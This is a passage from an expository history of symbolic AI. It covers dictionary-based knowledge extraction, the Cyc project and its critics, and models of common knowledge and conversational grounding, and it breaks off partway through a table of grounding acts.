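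The figure of 1 per cent also holds only if definitions give the meaning of a word well enough to learn it, which critics of definitions dispute. The meanings of the seed words have to come from outside the dictionary. Harnad argues that people learn these words by seeing, handling and sorting the things they name. For a symbolic program, a researcher had to code them by hand.

### One hundred kitchen utensils

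In *An Assessment of Semantic Information Automatically Extracted from Machine Readable Dictionaries* (1991), Véronis and Ide published what they believed was the first measurement of how good the extracted meanings were. They chose 100 words for kitchen utensils, such as "cup", "fork" and "saucepan", and extracted their "kind of" links from five dictionaries: Collins, COBUILD, Longman, the Oxford Advanced Learner's and Webster's Ninth. They compared the results with a hierarchy they had built by hand.

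They had deliberately made the test easy. The words named concrete objects, and "kind of" links were the easiest to extract. Véronis and Ide also chose the senses by hand, so mistakes of the kind that Bruce and Guthrie measured would have come on top of these faults:

| Fault | Share of definitions, by dictionary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The link goes to too general a term | 21–34% | In Collins, a bottle is a vessel but a cup is only a container |
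| The head noun does not name a kind | 0–3% | In Webster's, a corkscrew is a "piece" of metal |
| The definition gives one kind where two apply | 8–14% | A saucepan is both a pot and a pan, but each dictionary gives only one |
| The definition lists alternatives with "or" | 7–10% | In Collins, a utensil is an implement, tool or container |
| The link leads into a circle | 7–11% | In Collins, a tool is an implement, and an implement may be a tool |

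Altogether, between 55 and 70 per cent of the information from each dictionary was, in their word, "garbled". That is a little strong for the most common fault, which is vagueness, as when a program classes a cup as a container. Other faults lead to false statements. Collins defines a spatula as a utensil, and "container" is one of the alternatives in the definition of "utensil", so a program that treats every alternative as true will conclude that a spatula is a kind of container.

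Longman's defining vocabulary made the most common fault worse. A dipper is a kind of ladle, and Collins defines it as one. Longman's editors couldn't, because "ladle" was not on their list, so they defined both dippers and ladles as spoons. The restricted vocabulary made Longman's definitions easy to parse, but it also removed many of the distinctions that a program was supposed to learn from them.

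Véronis and Ide could repair much of the damage by merging the dictionaries. Three of them define a basin as a container, one as a vessel and one as a bowl. Bowls are vessels and vessels are containers, so the merging program drops the two more general terms and keeps "bowl". When neither of two terms is more general, it keeps both, so a saucepan is classified as both a pot and a pan. The program ignores lists with "or". In every such case, at least one other dictionary gave a usable term.

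After merging, only about 6 per cent of the links were faulty, and most of these were still too general. For example, none of the five dictionaries defines a teapot as a pot, although three define a coffeepot as one. But Véronis and Ide matched the senses across the dictionaries by hand. They also dealt with circular definitions by adding categories that have no name in English, such as one that covers tools, utensils, implements and instruments, and a person had to decide which categories to create. They expected a larger and less carefully chosen set of words to give different results.

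### What lexicographers leave to the reader

Ide and Véronis (1993), in *Knowledge extraction from machine-readable dictionaries*, reviewed fifteen years of this research and questioned its two main assumptions, that dictionaries contain the knowledge language programs need and that programs can extract it fairly easily. They found the results disappointing on both counts.

Ide and Véronis point out in *Machine Readable Dictionaries* that early reports of extraction often claimed success rates of around 98 per cent, but that in a well-known case success meant only finding the head noun. Other information is much harder to find. In Collins, a jug is a vessel "having a handle", a kettle is a container "with a handle", a ladle is "long-handled", and people carry a basket "by means of a handle". A program needs a rule for each of these phrases, and Ide and Véronis thought that finding all the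 variants could easily take more work than writing the facts by hand.

The basket example shows a deeper problem. A program that reads "carried by means of a handle" should infer that the handle is part of the object, but it should not infer the same about the wagon in "carried by means of a wagon". To tell the two apart, it already needs some knowledge of handles and wagons, which is the sort of knowledge the dictionary was meant to supply. Guo's answer was to code the basic knowledge first and let the program build on it. Ide and Véronis wrote that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated a method of this kind.

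Dictionaries leave out much common-sense knowledge. Three French dictionaries all include the hard stone in their entries for "peach", but none includes it for "apricot". In Collins, no definition directly connects "lawn" with "house" or "ash" with "tobacco". Lexicographers have little space and can rely on readers to supply such facts. People in conversation also leave common-sense knowledge unstated. Dictionaries are therefore a poor source of communal common ground, because lexicographers take so much of it for granted.

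Choosing the right sense of a word also assumes that exactly one of the dictionary's senses fits. Ide and Véronis cite a study by Adam Kilgarriff, who compared words in a collection of English texts with their entries in Longman. Of 69 words with more than one sense, 60 had at least one use that he could not confidently assign to a single sense, sometimes because several fitted and sometimes because none did. A program that always picks one of Longman's senses will get some of these uses wrong, however good its rules are.

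Wilks's group recognized the risk. Guthrie and colleagues called it "a strong assumption" that a fallible learner's dictionary contained what a language program needs, and said they would test it as a hypothesis.

### MindNet

Microsoft's researchers took the idea further than most. *MindNet* (Richardson, Dolan and Vanderwende, 1998) describes a network that a program built from the definitions and example sentences in two dictionaries, Longman and the American Heritage. The program used the general English parser behind Microsoft Word 97's grammar checker, so the researchers did not have to write a separate grammar for definitions.

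MindNet contained many types of links besides "kind of", including links for parts, purposes, causes and typical objects. From a definition of "car", it recorded that a car is a vehicle, has wheels, is driven by a motor and carries people. It kept the structure of each definition whole and indexed it under every important word in it, so a search for "wheel" would find "car" even if the entry for "wheel" did not mention cars. This indexing recovered much information that a program reading one entry at a time would miss.

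The program could also follow paths through several definitions and give each path a weight. "Pen" and "pencil", for example, are connected through "draw", because people use both for drawing. Microsoft's researchers used such paths to judge how similar two words were and to help choose between a word's senses. A few faulty links may not change the results of these tasks, because the program compares many paths, but an inference rule that relies on a single link can produce a false conclusion if that link is wrong.

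In the early 2000s, Microsoft used MindNet's format in a system that translated technical documents. The system stored matching pieces of sentence structure in two languages, learnt from existing human translations. The network was useful for storing language data, but most of the system's translation data came from ordinary text.

Ide and Véronis had also seen researchers turning from dictionaries to large collections of text, and they worried that the value of the earlier work would be forgotten. "Have we wasted our time?" is a heading in their paper. They conceded that fully automatic extraction had produced "little more than a handful of limited and imperfect taxonomies". But they thought the work had taught researchers a lot about the structure of dictionaries and the kinds of knowledge that programs need. It had also contributed to a common format for encoding dictionaries and to new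 designs for databases of words.

Ide and Véronis still regarded dictionaries as among the best stores of knowledge available, provided that people corrected and combined what programs found in them. They expected people to build future knowledge bases from several dictionaries and text collections at once, with the help of extraction tools. Researchers had turned to automatic extraction because they assumed that nobody could build a large knowledge base by hand. Ide and Véronis doubted this because lexicographers had been doing so for more than 200 years.

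## Writing common sense by hand: the Cyc project

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His staff wrote down common sense one statement at a time in a formal language. He expected that after about ten years the program would have enough knowledge to acquire the rest by reading. The project had been running for nine years when Ide and Véronis questioned, in 1993, whether it was impossible to build a large knowledge base by hand.

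### Knowledge before learning

Before Cyc, Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb, got as far as prime numbers, and then found little else of interest. When Lenat added rules, it made progress again, but never for long. He concluded that a learning program soon uses up the knowledge its author gives it.

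*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) applied this lesson to artificial intelligence in general. Expert systems, which use hand-written rules to solve problems in one specialty, failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because it had reddish spots. Human experts fall back on general knowledge when their specialist knowledge runs out, but these programs had none. Lenat and his colleagues argued that machine learning and language understanding, two apparent ways to acquire this knowledge, both required it to begin with.

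Their reason was that people learn something new by finding a similar thing they already know and noting the differences. The staff worked the same way, and could describe tigers by copying the entry for lions and editing it. The more a knowledge base contains, the more likely it is to have something close enough to copy.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, made the same argument about reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. A program needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell the difference, but most of what it could learn about them is in texts it can't yet read. Lenat's solution was to write the first million statements by hand, which he called priming the pump.

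This argument depends on the claim that a program cannot learn such knowledge from the statistics of text, and Lenat said that statistics do not resolve these pronouns. He was wrong, because language models trained on text now resolve them routinely. In 1984, however, no statistical program existed that could have shown this.

### What an encyclopedia leaves out

The group planned to encode a one-volume encyclopedia together with the knowledge its writers took for granted. They began with the article on coke, a hard, grey, porous fuel made by heating coal without air. They first entered the facts stated in the article, including that coke's hardness was high. When they tried to answer questions with this entry, they noticed that coke is hard for a solid fuel but not compared with diamond, so they had to change how they represented hardness.

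Next they moved any knowledge that was not specific to an entry into a more general one. Almost everything they had written about irrigation, for example, turned out to be about transporting things. Then they looked for facts the article didn't mention, such as that each half of a broken piece of coke is still a piece of coke, or that people run an industrial process because its products are worth more than its inputs. They were surprised by how much of this unstated knowledge concerned money and motives.

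Understanding two short sentences can require a lot of common sense: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader assumes that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. This assumption depends on knowing that news of famous people travels further than news of, say, Napoleon's barber, that famous people hear about one another, and that enemies take an interest in each other's fate.

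The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. Lenat and his colleagues estimated that the work would take 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day. In 1985, each article still required dozens of new common-sense entries. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles. If it did not, they wrote, they might have to find new ways of organising the knowledge to stop it from "continuing to explode in size".

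The group later turned from the articles to the knowledge readers need to understand them. By 1995 Lenat described the work as automating the white space in documents. His examples included "You have to be awake to eat" and "You cannot remember events that have not happened yet". Dictionaries and encyclopedias would not print these because readers would find them confusing or insulting.

### Forecasts and totals

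Lenat repeatedly forecast when Cyc would start to learn by itself:

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | In about ten years, the group would encode a desk encyclopedia and the common sense behind it | By 1995 it had spent about 100 person-years and written a million general statements, mostly of common sense |
| 1990 | By 1995, Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn mainly by reading | In 1995 people still entered the knowledge, and Lenat placed his hopes in the next ten years |
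| 1995 | Language understanding and machine learning would make great progress with Cyc by 2005 | In 2006, a system that turned text into Cyc's language got about half its sentences right |
| 2001 | Members of the public would help Cyc reach 100 million statements by 2007 | Cyc had about 15 million in 2015 |
| 2016 | Cyc was essentially done, apart from specialist knowledge | In 2023 people still checked each new rule by hand |

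Lenat didn't always sound so confident. He wrote in 1995 that he and Mary Shepherd had started the project "knowing we had little chance of success". *Douglas B. Lenat* (Erdem, 2023) quotes his advice that anyone with a 2–10 per cent chance of dramatically changing how the world works should take it.

Most of the totals come from *Cyc*, a critical history of the project by Yuxi Liu, published in 2025. Liu puts the totals for forty years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That works out at a little under $7 a rule and 15,000 rules per person per year. Cyc's staff once estimated that a rule took 80 minutes to write and test, which would allow about 1,500 in a working year of 2,000 hours. Most of the 30 million must therefore be simpler facts or have come from faster methods.

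The number of statements is a poor measure of knowledge. By 1995 Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. Under one rule, any two occupations were more or less independent unless one was a kind of the other. This rule and a thousand statements such as "Surgeons are doctors" made another million, such as "Surgeons are rarely masons", unnecessary. Lenat called the exact count a red herring, although his forecasts often relied on it.

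### A rule in CycL

Cyc began with entries and slots, much like Schank's acts. These were awkward for representing relations among three things, such as Austin lying between Dallas and San Antonio, and beliefs about what other people want. Common ground consists largely of such beliefs. The group therefore moved to CycL, a language based on predicate logic, which is used to express relations among things and includes symbols for "every" and "some".

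"You have to be awake to eat" could look like this in CycL. The names are simplified, and those beginning with a question mark are variables:

    (#$implies
      (#$and (#$isa ?E #$EatingEvent)
             (#$performedBy ?E ?P))
      (#$awakeDuring ?P ?E))

In words, if E is an event of eating and P is the one who does it, then P is awake during E. Now suppose a user says that John had breakfast at nine. The program stores the first two of these statements, and the third is already in the knowledge base:

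    (#$isa #$Breakfast-27 #$EatingBreakfast)
    (#$performedBy #$Breakfast-27 #$John)
    (#$genls #$EatingBreakfast #$EatingEvent)

The program can then work out that John was awake:

1. The relation `genls` says that every case of eating breakfast is a case of eating, so Breakfast-27 is an event of eating.
2. The rule applies, with Breakfast-27 as E and John as P.
3. The program adds `(#$awakeDuring #$John #$Breakfast-27)`.

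If the user then asks whether John slept until ten, the program can answer no, provided it also has rules about times and being awake. It can show the user each step of its reasoning, which was one of the main attractions of the design.

CycL treats the breakfast as an object with its own name, Breakfast-27, so the user can add later that it took place in the kitchen or that John enjoyed it. The program stores each remark as another statement about Breakfast-27. In Conceptual Dependency, Schank had to fix an act's slots in advance.

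### Keeping contradictions apart

Rules of this kind have exceptions. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery, and in total darkness you can see neither. One way Cyc dealt with exceptions was to treat most statements as true only by default, so that a more specific statement could override them. For example, a program given the fact that Pingu is a bird infers that Pingu can fly, then withdraws that conclusion when given the fact that Pingu is a penguin.

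The second way was to put each statement in a context, which Cyc's builders called a microtheory. A microtheory groups statements that share the same assumptions. The one for everyday sight might assume a healthy adult in good light. Two microtheories can also contradict each other:

    (#$ist #$EverydayWorldMt
      (#$not (#$thereExists ?X (#$isa ?X #$Vampire))))
    (#$ist #$HorrorStoriesMt
      (#$thereExists ?X (#$isa ?X #$Vampire)))

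The relation `ist` means "is true in". In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a single store containing both claims about vampires would be useless. With microtheories, the program can discuss a horror story without concluding that vampires exist. The horror microtheory can still inherit general knowledge, such as the fact that people have noses.

Cyc's builders gave up assigning a numerical certainty to each statement. They rarely knew the real probabilities, and having dozens of people invent figures for hundreds of thousands of rules would have produced a mess. Instead, Cyc gathered arguments for and against a conclusion and compared them. Staff could also state that one rule was more reliable than another.

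Lenat compared microtheories to Schank's scripts, since there was one for a wedding, one for a camping trip, and so on. He thought Schank would have built something like Cyc long before if he had persevered. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy. Even a trained specialist could need several minutes to decide where a statement belonged, and a program that learned by reading would have to make the same decision for each sentence.

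Lenat also mentioned very short-lived contexts, such as a single point in a conversation when "now", "it" and "he" have definite meanings. Cyc set up a temporary microtheory for each session of questions, so that a user could refer to "your previous answer". This microtheory recorded the exchange between user and program, but to serve as common ground it would also have had to record which of Cyc's answers the user had accepted.

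### Making inference affordable

Rieger's MEMORY had generated more inferences than it could handle, even though it had only a tiny fraction of Cyc's knowledge. A general method of logical proof would have had the same problem, so Lenat gave up completeness, the guarantee that a program will find every conclusion that follows from its statements.

Cyc stored its knowledge on two levels. People wrote and read statements in CycL, and a translator turned these into other forms that were faster to compute with. For example, to find out whether a whale can be a fish, a general prover would search through rules about categories that exclude each other. A special-purpose module could instead follow the links upward from "whale" and "fish" until it reached two categories marked as having no members in common.

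Cyc had two special representations in 1986, 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100, each with its own inference method. The modules that ran these methods posted partial results in a shared workspace, where other modules could build on them, and a few supervising modules chose which methods to try. The most general prover was so slow that the whole system ran faster without it, and Cycorp, the company that had taken over the project, switched it off in 2010.

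The design made a very large knowledge base usable, but it added another kind of manual work. When Cyc ran out of time on a question, the staff often asked a human expert for a shortcut and wrote it into the program. Cyc therefore could not necessarily use every fact in its knowledge base.

Stephen Wolfram, who built a question-answering system of a different kind, recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. Wolfram agreed with Lenat that artificial intelligence needs a great deal of knowledge of the world, but thought that logic alone was not enough. He described Lenat's way of encoding that knowledge as a classic one that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised. Unlike Leibniz, Lenat had a machine to do the reasoning and a staff to supply the primitive terms.

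### Getting from English to CycL

The encyclopedia's statement that grebes have small wings shows why it was so hard to get knowledge out of text. Lenat and his colleagues found six possible meanings. The wings might be short in centimetres, shorter than one would expect of a water bird, or small beside the grebe's other parts. The writer meant that a grebe's wings are small for its body when compared with those of other water birds. Each reading needs a different statement in CycL, and a program cannot tell from the grammar which one to write.

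Turning CycL into English was much easier, and Cyc could do it by about 2000. For the other direction, Cyc had a dictionary of some 200,000 words and phrases and several methods, which ranged from quick and crude to slow and careful:

- The quickest looked for keywords. A sentence containing "embassy", "grenade" and "attack" was probably about an attack on an embassy.
- Templates picked out particular phrases. In "A was involved in kidnapping B", A is the kidnapper and B the victim.
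- Other templates used the types of words. "The heart of" followed by a city means its centre.
- The slowest method parsed the whole sentence and built its meaning from the parts.

In 1994, Cyc's developers reported that the grammatical part could handle about 75 per cent of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of *USA Today*. A correct parse still doesn't settle what "small" means. The 2006 system combined parsing with a check against Cyc's knowledge. Human reviewers judged that it got about half its sentences right, so about half of its additions would have been wrong if it had added its results unchecked.

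Cycorp also tried adding knowledge through conversation. From 2000 to 2004, the American defence research agency DARPA funded KRAKEN, a set of tools that let experts with no training in logic do this. An expert typed English, and the tools translated it into CycL and back so the expert could see how the program had interpreted it. The tools also guided the expert through creating a concept and stating facts about it. This exchange was grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense, though on a small scale.

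A later tool from Cycorp made such a check when a user entered "skating boy", asking whether this meant a boy who was skating or one who skated professionally. The tool belonged to a knowledge base on terrorism, and an intelligence specialist with a little training could use it to enter up to 100 statements an hour. That is far faster than one rule in 80 minutes, but most of the entries were facts of a familiar kind, such as when someone had founded a group.

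General rules remained a job for trained staff. Even in 2023, after Cycorp had introduced games and language tools to speed up entry, people checked every new rule by hand, deciding whether it was true by default, whether it was general enough, and which microtheories it belonged in. A chemist may know what happens in a reaction but be unable to make these decisions.

Users asked Cyc questions through a similar exchange. In one project, doctors at the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find patients for studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the example "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a type of heart operation. Cyc suggested possible meanings for parts of the question, the doctor clicked on the right ones, and Cyc assembled them into a formal query. The doctor's choices helped Cyc interpret questions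 that it could not reliably interpret alone, but the doctor had to keep to a narrow subject and a restricted kind of English.

### What outsiders could measure

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, went to see Cyc in April 1994. One demonstration retrieved pictures by the meaning of their captions. A request for someone relaxing produced a picture of men in beachwear with surfboards, although the caption did not contain the word "relaxing". Pratt had also brought a long list of everyday questions, most of which were beyond the program. In a mailing-list reply to the article *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, one reader called Pratt's report "a pretty big black eye" for Cyc, which had half a million rules at the time. The visit exposed gaps in Cyc's knowledge, but it could not show whether more rules would fill them.

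Lenat also claimed that a project starting from Cyc would need to write much less new knowledge. Paul Cohen and his colleagues tested this in the first year of a DARPA programme that ran from 1997 to 1999. They found that some kinds of existing knowledge helped more than others, and that the amount developers reused depended on several factors.

Lenat later gave much more favourable figures for the Cleveland Clinic project. It had needed 120,000 new statements, about 0.5 per cent of the knowledge base, and 95 per cent of the statements that Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already there. This suggests a lot of reuse, but the reused statements may have been mainly about things like dates and quantities, which a much smaller knowledge base could also contain. Lenat also offered no comparison with a system built without Cyc.

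Project Halo compared Cyc with two other systems. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams, one of them from Cycorp, to encode 70 pages of the syllabus for an advanced chemistry exam taken by American school students. The systems then had to answer questions that the teams had not seen before and explain their answers. All three did about as well as the median student. This showed that people can write down a limited body of knowledge well enough for a program to solve new problems with it. But the other two teams got similar results without Cyc's store of common sense. Specialists on each team also translated the exam questions into formal language, so the test did not measure whether the programs could read them.

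Cyc also generated scenarios for possible terrorist attacks. According to American press reports in 2003, these included terrorists sending anthrax through the post, which Cyc had predicted might happen six months before somebody did it, and a thousand dolphins carrying explosives to attack the Hoover Dam. A program that combines facts freely will produce some good ideas, so a fair test would need the complete list of its predictions.

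Nobody has published a systematic evaluation of Cyc as a whole. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour symbolic methods, complained about this in 2015. They could not tell how much of Cyc dealt with common sense and how much with specialised matters such as medical records. Davis added in 2016 that most researchers regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure, and suggested that its builders choose any task they liked and show that Cyc excels at it.

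Outsiders had trouble getting access to Cyc from the early years. Phil Goetz said in a newsgroup discussion that Cyc was free but users had to sign a nondisclosure agreement (Goetz and Sandvik 1994). He had asked MCC for Cyc seven months earlier, to use in interactive fiction, but the promised forms had never arrived. Cycorp released a public subset called OpenCyc in 2001 and stopped distributing it in 2017. A version for researchers ended in 2019.

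Cycorp, which Lenat had founded in 1995 to continue the project, survived all the same. In its first decade, about half its revenue came from the American government. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that asked Cyc for help with problems such as terrorism, insider trading and databases. It also quotes Ramanathan Guha, an early member of the project who later worked at Google, as saying that techniques rooted in Cyc, such as those for representing context, have touched most people's lives. Cyc may have been more useful as a source of ideas than as a product. Its known commercial uses are mostly specialist systems and ways of searching several databases at once, which other companies also sell.

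### Facts and know-how

Some critics thought no amount of data entry could succeed. In 1991 the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith reviewed a long defence of Cyc's principles by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems. Smith objected that they went from broad intuitions to engineering without working through the difficult concepts in between. He also argued that what a statement means depends on who is using it, where and for what. For example, writing "the shop is near" in logic doesn't settle whether it is near for a walker or for a driver.

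Lenat had little patience for waiting on philosophers, who he said suffered from a "Hamlet syndrome" that kept them from acting. Microtheories are a partial answer to Smith, because the staff can write a separate one for walkers. But somebody has to notice that the difference matters, which the staff could do in advance for common cases. The program also has to work out which microtheory the speaker is using, and it has to do this anew in each conversation.

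The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that common sense is mostly skill. People know how far to stand from someone they are talking to and adjust the distance for a friend, a stranger or a noisy room, but hardly anyone could write down the rule. Dreyfus thought that such skills come from having a body and growing up among other people.

Lenat replied that a body was neither necessary nor sufficient, and spoke of a "mystical worship of physical embodiment". He pointed to Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and had never used her hands, yet she was articulate and well informed, largely because other people had read to her. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had feelings and a body, which other people moved about in the world. Her case shows that a person can become well informed while missing a good deal of ordinary experience, but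 it is weak evidence that a program with no such experience could do the same.

Dreyfus's example is a weaker objection to a program that only exchanges text. The program never has to choose how far to stand from someone, and a few default rules would let it answer most questions about personal distance. Dreyfus's objection about relevance is harder to answer. People usually see at once which facts matter in a situation, whereas Cyc had to search for them among millions. Cyc relied on a thousand special-purpose methods to do this, and they worked best in subjects for which somebody had prepared them.

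### Why Cyc did not start to read

Lenat's usual explanation was that Cyc needed more knowledge, but the target kept rising. He originally aimed for a million statements, and by 1991 the expected break-even point was 10 million. Cyc had a million by 1995 and had passed 10 million by 2015, but neither milestone led to learning by reading. Lenat could fairly reply that the number of statements is a misleading measure, but he then needed another. The 1985 plan contained a good one, the number of new common-sense entries that each article required. The totals he announced later do not show whether this number ever fell as he had expected.

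Others blame the formalism. Former employees have written anonymously that formal logic is a poor model of human thought, and that programmers sometimes wrote special code to produce answers that Lenat believed came from general principles. Nobody has confirmed these accounts. The published design gives them some support, since Cyc kept logic for stating knowledge but relied more and more on special-purpose methods for reasoning with it. This made Cyc laborious to extend, but it doesn't show that CycL couldn't express the content of an ordinary text.

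The evidence best supports a third explanation, that Cyc could not reliably translate sentences into CycL. Reviewers found that this step was wrong half the time, and the successful applications avoided it by having users choose among interpretations. Lenat came close to accepting this explanation in his last paper, written with Marcus in 2023, where he acknowledged that language models were often better than Cyc at understanding English.

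Lenat had argued for decades that a program could not read without hand-written common sense, and that statistical systems only matched patterns. But he now hoped that a statistical system would translate English into CycL. In his history of the project, Liu finds this close to a contradiction. A language model cannot translate the sentence about the police and the demonstrators without identifying who "they" are, and Cyc was supposed to supply the knowledge needed to do that. Lenat's position can be defended if reading a sentence takes less common sense than reasoning from it through many steps. In that case, though, Cyc's knowledge is no longer the key to reading, which it was in the original plan.

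Cycorp's own staff had full access to Cyc, so secrecy cannot explain why it failed to read. But because of that secrecy, it is still hard to tell the other explanations apart. Lenat often cited sentences like the one about the demonstrators as a test of real understanding, and researchers had public collections of them from the 2010s, but Cycorp published no score. Scores from different years would have shown whether Cyc improved as its knowledge grew.

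### Joining Cyc to language models

Lenat and Marcus proposed to combine the two approaches. They valued language models for their fluency and breadth, and Cyc for reasoning that a person can check step by step. They described several ways in which each could help the other:

- Cyc could check what a language model produces and reject false statements.
- Cyc could supply true statements for training the model, including inferences that nobody has bothered to write down.
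- The model could suggest new facts and rules for Cyc, which people or Cyc would then check.
- Cyc could provide a chain of reasons and sources for an answer.

All of these depend on translation between English and CycL. If a model mistranslates a user's sentence, Cyc will reason correctly about something the user did not say. The user might notice the error if the program first translated its interpretation back into English, as KRAKEN did. Cyc can reject a false statement only if its own knowledge bears on it. The paper was a proposal and reported no test of a combined system.

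Lenat died on 31 August 2023, a few weeks after the paper appeared. Cycorp was still offering Cyc to businesses in 2025, as an alternative to systems that cannot explain their answers. Liu wrote to ask who now led the company, how large the knowledge base was and whether Cyc had been run on any public test of reasoning, but received no reply.

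## Keeping a symbolic record of what two speakers share

Cyc could store what it had told a user during a session, but not whether the user had understood or accepted it. Other researchers built programs that contained far less knowledge of the world than Cyc, but kept track of which remarks were still unresolved and which ones both sides could rely on. To design such a record, the researchers first had to decide when a remark counts as shared.

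### Two generals and a messenger

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use the strictest definition. They write E*p* for "everyone in the group knows *p*", E²*p* for "everyone knows that everyone knows *p*", and so on. The group has common knowledge of *p*, written C*p*, if this holds at every level:

    Cp = Ep and E²p and E³p and so on without end

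For two people, A and B, the series includes "A knows *p*", "B knows that A knows *p*", "A knows that B knows that A knows *p*" and every longer statement of the same kind.

Messages cannot produce common knowledge if any of them might get lost. The standard illustration is the coordinated attack. Two generals camp on hills above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if both attack at once, but a general who attacks alone will lose, so neither will move without being sure of the other. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. On this particular night, he gets through every time:

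| Message delivered | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Let's attack at dawn" | B knows the plan | A does not know that B knows |
| B confirms | A knows that B knows | B does not know that A knows this |
| A confirms the confirmation | B knows that A knows that B knows | A does not know whether this message arrived |

Each delivery adds one level, and the generals need all of them. No other exchange of messages would work either. If some plan worked, the sender of the last message delivered would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other would have to attack even if it had not arrived, so the plan would also work without that message. The same argument removes each earlier message in turn until none is left, which is impossible because B would then never have heard of the attack.

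Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, practical networks of computers can never achieve common knowledge. Conversation has the same problem, because any nod or "uh-huh" might go unnoticed.

Checking only two or three levels can lead to misunderstanding, even though nobody demands such certainty in everyday life. Clark and Marshall give an example in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*. Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that the Roxy cinema is showing *A Day at the Races*. A later edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*, and Bob circles the correction in red. Ann sees his circle, but Bob doesn't know that she has seen it. Ann now knows which film is on, and knows that Bob knows. But if she asks him whether he has seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*, because as far as he can tell she has read only the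 early edition.

Clark and Marshall then give cases where three and even four levels are not enough, and a method for constructing more. By then the cases are getting far-fetched, with Ann using a mirror to watch Bob watching her. Clark and Marshall accept that somebody who checks only the fourth level will rarely make a mistake. As an alternative, they describe looking for evidence that makes the checking unnecessary.

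### Evidence that both can see

Lewis had already based common ground on a shared event instead of the endless series. Clark and Marshall say the evidence can come from belonging to the same community, as with communal common ground, or from copresence, which means being together when something happens.

A puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss shows how much copresence adds. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both say no. When he asks again, both say yes. Alice reasoned that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes the first time. Bob reasoned the same way about her. If the father had told each child privately, it would not have helped,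 because Alice would not have known that Bob had heard it.

Both people also need to rely on the same evidence. In an example of Clark's, a father and son each believe they have an understanding that the father will be home at six. The father relies on a note he left that his son never read, and the son relies on a note of his own that his father never got. They agree about the time, but neither is justified in treating it as shared. This is another reason for a program to store each shared entry with the utterance behind it. If the user turns out to have misheard the utterance, the program can find everything that depended on it.

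Evidence also varies in quality. Two people who look at a shell together have excellent evidence that both know it is there, but poor evidence that both know it is six years old.

### Well enough for current purposes

Grounding never aims at certainty, only at understanding that is good enough for current purposes. Clark and Edward Schaefer built a model on this criterion in 1989. They divided conversation into contributions, each of which has a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. Traum, in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, reproduces their list of the kinds of evidence, from the strongest to the weakest. The examples here are possible replies to "Ann gave me the red folder":

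| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeating all or part of what the speaker said | "The red folder." |
| Demonstrating what one has understood | "So you've got it now." |
| Acknowledging | "Uh-huh." |
| Starting the next relevant contribution | "Did she say why?" |
| Continuing to pay attention | The listener keeps looking at the speaker |

This threatens to bring back the generals' problem, because the other person also has to hear and understand "uh-huh". Clark and Brennan answer that some kinds of evidence need no acceptance of their own. In their example of the book number, the exchange ends when the caller who asked for it says "Thanks very much", which shows that the caller has understood the "yes" before it and also moves the conversation on. Traum was not fully satisfied, because the model has no clear rule for which utterances need acceptance.

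He also doubted the order of the list. Repeating "the red folder" shows that the listener heard the words, but replying "so you've got it now" shows that they understood them. A relevant next remark is good evidence of understanding only if it would have made no sense without the previous one, as with a short answer to a question. A remark that would have been just as relevant anyway shows little more than that the listener didn't object.

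Traum's main complaint was that a program cannot use the model while a conversation is going on. In his example, one person says, "Move the boxcar to Corning", and then, "and load it with oranges". The two instructions form a single presentation if the other person says "ok" only after both, but two presentations if an "ok" comes between them. When the first instruction arrives, the program cannot determine whether the presentation is complete, because that depends on what is said next. Clark and Schaefer could decide such cases because they were studying transcripts of finished conversations.

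How much evidence people give also depends on the medium. Traum reports that in one collection of spoken planning dialogues, over 93 per cent of substantive turns drew some grounding response. When people solved a mystery together by typing, with a shared whiteboard, only 41 per cent of messages did. A whiteboard stays in view, so there is less need to confirm what is on it. Traum proposed that a program should weigh the effort of asking against how much the information matters and how much clearer a check would make it. A program should ask which folder the contracts are in if it is about to send them abroad, but it needn't interrupt a story about Ann to ask.

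### Seven acts

Traum and James Allen, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, had already published an alternative in 1992. It labels each utterance as it arrives with one or more of seven grounding acts:

| Act | What it does |
|---|---|
| Initiate | Starts a new unit of information |
| Continue | Adds to a unit that the same person has open |
| Acknowledge | Shows or claims understanding |
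| Repair | Corrects the unit or supplies something missing |
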